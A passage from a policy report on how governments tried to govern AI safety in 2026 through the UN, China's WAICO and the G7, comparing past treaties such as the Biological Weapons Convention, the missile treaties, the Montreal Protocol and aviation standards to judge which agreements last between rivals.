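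Specialists were divided about the first Dialogue in a private discussion on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues report without naming the speakers. Several saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to shape how the world governs AI, while others found the talk abstract. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. Unless governments renew the mandate, the Dialogue will end a month before the Swiss summit.

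### What 29 states signed in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The same day, China published its 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. One point calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI and the sharing of information about threats. The plan also supports the UN's panel and Dialogue, but it sets no limit on what a model may do and does not assign anyone to run the tests.

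Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Ten were African and 12 Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela also signed. Eight more followed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

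The World AI Cooperation Organisation had 38 founding members by 9 November (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026). China had just become the first to ratify the agreement creating it. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). The organisation was still being set up in Shanghai.

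Unlike the summit declarations, this is a treaty, but its obligations appear to be about running an organisation rather than making AI safe. Another Xinhua report, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), lists the agreement's contents as the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. The organisation's three priorities are to help developing countries build up their AI, to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's role.

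The foreign ministry says the organisation will steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but Chinese officials have described no required tests, capability thresholds or inspections. 孙 and 周 were told that joining would not put "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI. A government could argue that a test for biological weapons is a necessary constraint, but the assurance was plainly meant to attract members who don't want constraints.

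Chinese officials issued two more action plans at the Shanghai conference, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). One is about AI ethics and the other is about cooperation and development. Tanner and colleagues list security governance among the second plan's eight areas, alongside computing and open ecosystems.

WAICO's work on technical standards may matter more than its aims. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising these standards among WAICO's main functions. If WAICO's members agreed on a position, they could vote together in ISO's AI committee, where just over a quarter of the votes is enough to defeat a draft. It is unclear how many of the 38 members take part in that committee, or whether they would follow Beijing's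 lead.

Specialists in the July discussion called the organisation more a public relations exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, but African states made up a third of the original signatories. They were more convincing in saying that China has helped other countries more by releasing open models than by making diplomatic promises. WAICO members that rely on these free models therefore have a reason to be wary of the biological rule, since a test could delay the models or keep them off the internet.

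Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said a handful of countries could not govern the technology. So the UN's leadership does not treat the organisation as a rival, although American officials do. A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese offers of partnership lead to dependence on China's infrastructure and "substandard" technical standards.

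### The G7 and the models Washington withdrew

The G7 is much smaller than the United Nations or China's organisation, but it includes the country with the leading AI developers. France hosted the G7 leaders in Évian from 15 to 17 June and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch.

Three days before the summit opened, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July. Ten days before the withdrawal, Donald Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Capelouto writes that the controls caused "massive disruptions" for foreign companies and governments that used Anthropic's Mythos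 and Fable models.

One government took a frontier model out of use for 19 days, which no summit text requires anyone to do, and it needed no treaty or vote. The episode supports the view that a rule on dangerous models depends mainly on the developer's home government. It also gave American allies a practical worry, because they had no say in a decision that cut off their own hospitals, firms and ministries.

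The Trump administration says it wants to share American AI selectively, with allies and partners it trusts. After June, those partners wanted to know how much protection this status would give them. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, at its summit on 25 and 26 June, bringing the total to 24. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

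Washington could use trusted access to promote safety by offering it to governments that protect models from theft and help to test them. This would give allies a reason to accept a common biological test. But an ally that fears losing access might hesitate to publish a bad test result for an American model. China's developers would remain outside any such scheme.

The G7 also had an offer of AI standards to consider. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, urged it to accept the offer on the condition that the standards be enforceable (*G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, Brookings, 1 July). Without enforcement, the standards would have much the same weakness as the promises companies made in Seoul. Tanner and colleagues, writing in August, do not list an agreement on the offer among the summit's results.

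The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations. The one most relevant to AI safety is about children, and it calls for chatbots that suit a user's age and for joint action against AI-generated child abuse material. The leaders also discussed how to share information about AI incidents. But they did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 scheme under which developers voluntarily report how they manage risks, even though officials had updated it in May. Of the three groups, only the G7 both includes the leading developers' home government and has a reporting scheme for companies, so it was well placed to go further.

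### What other countries want

Developing countries mostly want to avoid being left behind. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who co-chaired the Dialogue, told UN News that these countries fear AI is moving so fast that they may never catch up. The UN panel adds that countries differ in their influence over how AI develops as well as in their access to it. A government that only receives finished models has little control over what they refuse to do or which languages they handle well.

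Each route offers these countries part of what they want. At the UN they get an equal vote and independent evidence, but little money or technology. WAICO promises them training and open models, but China hosts the organisation and is by far its strongest member. The G7 invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to Évian as partners rather than members.

Many governments are trying to avoid depending on either power. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's information technology commission, told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" and that China was catching up. He is developing a national system that start-ups can build with models from either country. Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement three days after those remarks appeared. Cameroon is piloting a small model for its civil servants on an IBM computer.

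Richer middle powers worry more about losing access to AI, or having no influence over its rules, than about getting it in the first place. In Geneva, the EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Germany and the Netherlands might want the same thing, but they also joined Pax Silica, whose priority is growth. They can reasonably do both, though a government that needs American models will probably put less pressure on Washington over safety.

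### Choosing the easiest forum

| Forum | Members | Safety content | What it can decide | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assesses risks but recommends no policies | Its own findings | Voted against appointing the members | Voted for |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | One of four themes | Nothing binding | Took part at working level | Took part |
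| WAICO | 38 founding states | A general aim; officials have described no requirement | Its own programmes and shared positions on standards | Not a member | Founder and host |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | Child safety, incident sharing and voluntary company reports | Political declarations | Member | Not a member |

When several bodies deal with the same problem, a government can take it to the one with the weakest requirements, a practice known as forum shopping. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict forum gives a country benefits worth 6, but meeting its biological test requirement is a burden of 4, leaving a net benefit of 2. A lax forum gives benefits worth 3 and requires nothing. If the country can join only one, it picks the lax forum because the net benefit is larger.

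Countries can usually join both forums, so the choice depends on whether the benefits overlap. If the benefits are different, such as training from one and chips from the other, the country gets 3 + 2 = 5 by joining both and accepts the test. If both offer the same kind of benefit, such as access to a capable model, the lax forum already supplies half of it. Joining the strict one too adds only 3, against a burden of 4, so the country stays away. A strict forum therefore needs to offer something its members can't get elsewhere. Assured access to the best American models would qualify for now, but it becomes less valuable as free Chinese models improve.

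Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and helped to found WAICO about three weeks later, which shows how easily a country can belong to both camps. 孙 and 周 report that WAICO's members remain free to work with anyone else. None of these bodies is strict at present, so governments don't need to leave one for a laxer one. The greater risk is that a government can cite several memberships as proof that it takes safety seriously without having accepted a single test.

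The opposite argument is that overlapping forums keep countries talking. American and Chinese officials held no official talks on AI for more than two years after May 2024, but during that time the UN set up its panel and scientists from both countries kept contributing to Bengio's other report. The United States no longer backs that report, but the UN panel gives governments a second account of much the same risks, including biological ones.

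The UN, the G7 and WAICO often stall for related reasons, which makes all three more likely to stall at once than if their problems were independent. American reluctance weakens the UN, limits the G7's ambitions and leaves WAICO without the government of the country where the leading developers are based. Specialists in the July discussion agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. They doubted that the UN would achieve much until the United States and China cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident.

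Competition between forums might also push a reluctant power to negotiate. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington sought AI talks because it feared the partnerships China had formed in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). The timing weakens this claim, since Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in May, two months before the signing.

The case for overlapping forums is harder to make for the risk thresholds promised in Seoul. After France left them out of the Paris statement, governments could have taken them to the UN or the G7, or written them into WAICO's plans. Governments discussed AI in all three in 2026, but none is known to have agreed to finish the thresholds in any of them. Having several forums made it easier to keep talking, but it also let governments in each forum leave the most difficult task to another.

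## Whether international agreements last when their members are rivals

If governments finished the risk thresholds they promised in Seoul and wrote them into an agreement, it would still have to survive changes of government, disputes over other issues and the temptation to cheat. No such agreement on AI exists, but rivals have made many on weapons, pollution and aircraft, and researchers have tried to measure the effects of those agreements.

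In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first study to combine the statistical evidence on treaties across many fields. Hoffman describes it in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured what a treaty achieved. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

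One study found that treaties on trade and finance mostly did what their members intended, but it found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. In those five fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is a bad sign for AI, because much of what governments and companies have promised is transparency.

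The evidence has gaps, however. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that researchers may not have studied some treaties well enough to detect a benefit. They also left out bilateral treaties, so their results don't cover the missile agreements between Washington and Moscow. And governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

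### Would they have done it anyway?

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, although few treaties carry penalties. Some scholars conclude that penalties are largely unnecessary, and that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of money and staff. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) disagreed in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, arguing that governments can achieve high compliance by choosing treaties that require little of them.

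A treaty is deep if its members must depart a long way from what they would have done without it. In one example, two countries tax each other's goods at 100% and consider a cut. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the deal. To protect a 5% cut, each country only has to threaten two rounds of high tariffs. Even a threat to retaliate forever can't support a cut deeper than about 37%.

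SALT II, the US–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, was shallow in this sense, though less so than the Bletchley Declaration. It allowed the number of missiles with several warheads to grow by 40% and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50–70%, so both sides could comply while building much of what they had planned.

Looking at what countries did before they signed a treaty helps show whether the treaty changed their behaviour. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Jana von Stein, 2005) does this for an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad. The share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the four years before they accepted the rule, so much of the change came before they were legally bound. After von Stein accounted for differences between the countries that signed and those that didn't, her estimate of the rule's effect fell from as much as 27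 percentage points to 13.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that intend to comply and also keep them complying when circumstances change. A country might drop its restrictions early because it is about to sign, which would also be an effect of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins compared signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed, a method called matching, and got an estimate close to the original.

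Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used matching to study the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14% for a member, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. If those chances held for 20 years, about 75% of nonmembers and 20% of members would pursue them at some point. But researchers can match countries only on what they can observe, and a government that wants nuclear weapons will hide its intentions, so statistics may not be able to show reliably whether the treaty reduces proliferation.

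### The Biological Weapons Convention

Case histories can show what the statistics miss, such as who could check compliance and what happened after someone cheated. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft included on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them, Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

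A few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a large expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme grew to 40–50 research and production sites, and by 1990 its scientists had tested 13 agents. Soviet biologists had their own reasons to support it, because their field had fallen behind. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that they used the military's interest to bring genetic engineering into the country.

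The head of a Soviet biological weapons laboratory defected in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times in little more than a year to end the programme, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, but left the officers who ran it in their posts. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visits, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to visitors in 2014.

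The Soviet Union suffered little beyond embarrassment for breaching the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty survived because the other members did not want to respond in the obvious way, by making biological weapons themselves. The United States had given them up in 1969, before the treaty existed. It also lost little by complying, since Soviet delivery systems could reach Europe and China but not the US mainland outside Alaska.

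The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system. According to the Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, members have used its complaint procedure only once, when Russia invoked it in 2022 over a debunked story about Ukraine. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, by contrast, gives international inspectors access. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty's safeguards, and that only North Korea has left.

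### The missile treaties

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 within four years. Each side inspected the other's bases and kept staff outside one of the other's missile factories. These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, before the development of the missile that later caused a dispute over the treaty.

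The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a missile banned under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and Russia denied it. New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control* counts more than 30 meetings with senior Russian officials about the dispute from 2013 onwards. The meetings did not resolve it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. It had also complained that China, which never joined, was free to build the missiles that the two members had given up.

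New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no limit on the two countries' strategic weapons.

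The United States and Russia reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). When the six months were up, there was still no dialogue. Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is much weaker than agreeing to limits (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

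Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, calls it naive to think that such agreements can ease tensions between adversaries. Both treaties ended, which supports him up to a point, but the INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles and lasted 31 years, longer than most governments can plan for. Downs and colleagues raise a better objection, that the deep arms cuts came as the Soviet system was collapsing and so may be weak evidence of what lasting rivals would accept. That applies less to INF, since both sides signed it four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

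### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 deals with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs and later to end it. They also banned trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined. From 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for alternatives, and China joined the protocol the following year.

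Governments report their own production figures, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 they announced that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had unexpectedly risen. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

The Montreal Protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article that otherwise finds environmental treaties weak. Downs and colleagues doubted the protocol deserved the credit. They cited research suggesting that polluters were already prepared to make the early cuts, and large chemical companies could sell the substitutes. But they wrote in 1996, before most developing countries had to make any cuts. The CFC-11 episode is better evidence that the protocol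 constrains people, because some factories still wanted to use the chemical and their own government stopped them.

### Aviation safety

Governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) under a convention they signed in 1944. Its standards cover areas such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and air traffic control. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970, although direct flights between Moscow and New York began in 1968. An airline that wants to land in another country has to satisfy that country's authorities, even if the two governments are rivals.

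A government that can't or won't follow an ICAO standard must report the difference, which lets it depart from the rule openly without leaving the system. Other governments can refuse to recognise its licences or aircraft if they fall below the minimum standards. ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has survived serious disputes between its members. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The following year ICAO's members added an explicit ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight to its founding convention, and the Soviet Union remained a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries closed their airspace to Russian airlines, ICAO issued a safety warning about Russia's handling of leased aircraft, and Russia lost its seat on the governing council but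 stayed in the organisation.

Aviation is a fairly easy test of trust between rivals. Ignoring a safety standard, such as the one for runway lights, gives a country little military advantage. A government that lets its airlines skip maintenance mostly endangers its own citizens, and a crash is hard to hide.

### What went with survival

| Agreement | Could rivals check? | Did the benefits continue? | What a breach cost | Members | Outcome |
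|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Yes, for members that didn't want the weapons | Diplomatic pressure | Nearly all states | In force, despite a huge secret breach |
| INF Treaty | Yes, until 2001 | Less as outsiders built such missiles | The other side could leave | Two at signing | Ended in 2019 |
| New START | Yes, until 2020 | Yes, but other quarrels outweighed them | The other side could leave | Two | Expired in 2026 |
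| Montreal Protocol | Yes, by measuring the air | Yes | Loss of trade and funding | Nearly all states | In force and mostly obeyed |
| Aviation standards | Yes | Yes, every day | Loss of access to foreign airports | Nearly all states | In force and mostly obeyed |

How long an agreement lasts is a separate question from whether it works. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted for half a century, although one of the states that drafted it broke it from the start. The INF Treaty achieved its purpose for decades before it ended. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, makes a similar point in a dispute over whether the more durable kinds of American agreement show greater commitment. An agreement can last because its members value it, or because none of them has a reason to end it.

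Good inspections were linked more closely to whether members complied with an agreement than to whether it lasted. The missile treaties had by far the most intrusive checks, and both ended. The agreements that lasted and worked gave members something they would lose by leaving, such as access to airports or trade in chemicals. This may also be why trade and finance treaties did well in Hoffman's study whether or not they had formal penalties.

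Whether an agreement lasted also depended on who bore the consequences of a breach. In aviation, members can shut out one unsafe airline and keep cooperating with everyone else, but the injured side in a missile treaty could only withdraw, which also released the violator from the treaty's limits.

The number of members is the most surprising condition. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to have more impact, but among the treaties discussed here, those with two members ended while nearly universal ones survived. A small group is easier to assemble and watch, but when there are only two members, either can end the agreement alone. In a larger treaty, one country that keeps making CFCs does some damage, but the other countries' restraint still helps.

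Technical content helps mainly because it lowers the gain from cheating. The form of a technical rule also seems to matter, judging by an agreement on oil tankers that Downs and colleagues also examine. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limits by three to thirty times. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead. An inspector can see whether a ship has these, and a port can detain a ship without the right certificate, which costs its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The problem and many of the countries stayed the same, so this is better evidence than a comparison between missiles and aircraft.

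Four cases are too few to show which condition makes an agreement last. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and aviation and Montreal have most of the favourable ones at once. The cases are also famous, were chosen because they differ, and leave out agreements that rivals never managed to sign. They are more useful for ruling out simple claims, such as that inspections are enough to save an agreement or that rivals never keep one.

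### Where the comparisons with AI break

A rule on testing models for biological risk has some of the favourable conditions, since the United States and China would both keep benefiting from it and gain little by cheating. Governments could also copy the tanker rule by barring uncertified models from their markets. A pact to slow down frontier AI looks more like the missile treaties. It would depend on two countries, either of which could end it by leaving, and the gains from cheating might be enormous.

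The comparison with missile treaties is weakened by private ownership. Governments owned the missiles they promised to destroy, but companies own the leading AI models, and a government could blame a breach on a developer it had failed to control. Aviation agreements and the Montreal Protocol are closer comparisons because they also dealt with private firms. Under the Montreal Protocol, chemical companies could sell a substitute for CFCs. An AI company could similarly sell a model that refuses to help with pathogens, but a company told not to build a more capable model would have no substitute to sell.

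AI also changes much faster than launchers or aircraft. New START counted the same kinds of weapon for 15 years, while a limit on computing power could be out of date in two or three. The biological convention avoids this problem because it bans a purpose instead of a list of techniques. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that lawyers generally read such treaties as technology-neutral, so the convention covers synthetic biology without mentioning it. Similar wording would keep an AI rule current but also make a breach easier to dispute.

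If members of the Montreal Protocol fail to reach consensus, they can vote to tighten the timetable for chemicals already on its list, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. A similar procedure would let governments lower an AI threshold within months. Washington and Beijing would probably resist it, because other countries could then vote to restrict their companies.

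The hardest difference to overcome is that inspectors cannot count AI models as they counted missiles. Copying a model also leaves no trace like that of CFCs in the air, which no government can hide. Chips are a little like missile launchers because they can be counted, but model weights are more like bacterial cultures, which are small, easy to multiply and can be kept in an ordinary laboratory. The Soviet biological weapons programme is therefore the most worrying precedent for a rule about models, and the one that most supports counting chips as well.

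### Do non-binding texts last longer?

Rivals might do better with non-binding agreements than with treaties. Such agreements need no ratification, and governments can revise them as the technology changes. A government that misses a target also has less reason to withdraw. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, add that breaking a binding treaty does more political damage to democratic leaders at home, so they may avoid joining one. Negotiating a treaty is also slow and expensive, and *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which draws on the global tobacco treaty, warns that the result may be unworkable.

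Hoffman's study gives this argument some support. He writes for Democracy Without Borders that studies measuring a treaty's effects from ratification found much smaller effects, and those measuring from its entry into force found none. He thinks negotiation itself changes what governments regard as normal. If so, a non-binding text could achieve much of the same change. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed when they were already changing course, as von Stein found at the International Monetary Fund.

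Critics can reply that non-binding agreements last because their members don't have to do anything. The World Health Organization has a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years after it was adopted, most interviewees in four rich countries reported no significant change in policy because of it, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*. Downs and colleagues similarly report that members of a plan to clean up the Mediterranean reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and that pollution then increased.

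The AI texts fit this reply fairly well. No government has needed to leave the Bletchley Declaration, since it is very hard to violate. The one firm deadline, set in Seoul, passed without anyone having to admit a breach. Companies have also rewritten the promises they made to stop.

Flexibility doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last, either. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States still left, effective 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. The handshake deal on nuclear weapons was even more flexible, and six months later it had led to no talks.

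Treaties can also leave room for change. Members of the tobacco convention adopted a separate protocol on smuggling in 2012, and it took effect in 2018. That would be too slow for AI, but governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol only two years after the general ozone convention it belongs to. An AI treaty built this way could begin with shared definitions and reporting, then add a limit once testers could measure the danger.

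A non-binding agreement can work if it commits its members to specific actions that others can observe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Cold War rivals agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks in advance. In Stockholm in 1986, still without a treaty, they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice period and allowed inspections that the host could not refuse. The American and Chinese governments could develop their channel for AI incidents in the same way, starting with a short list of events that each must report and adding to it as they gain experience.
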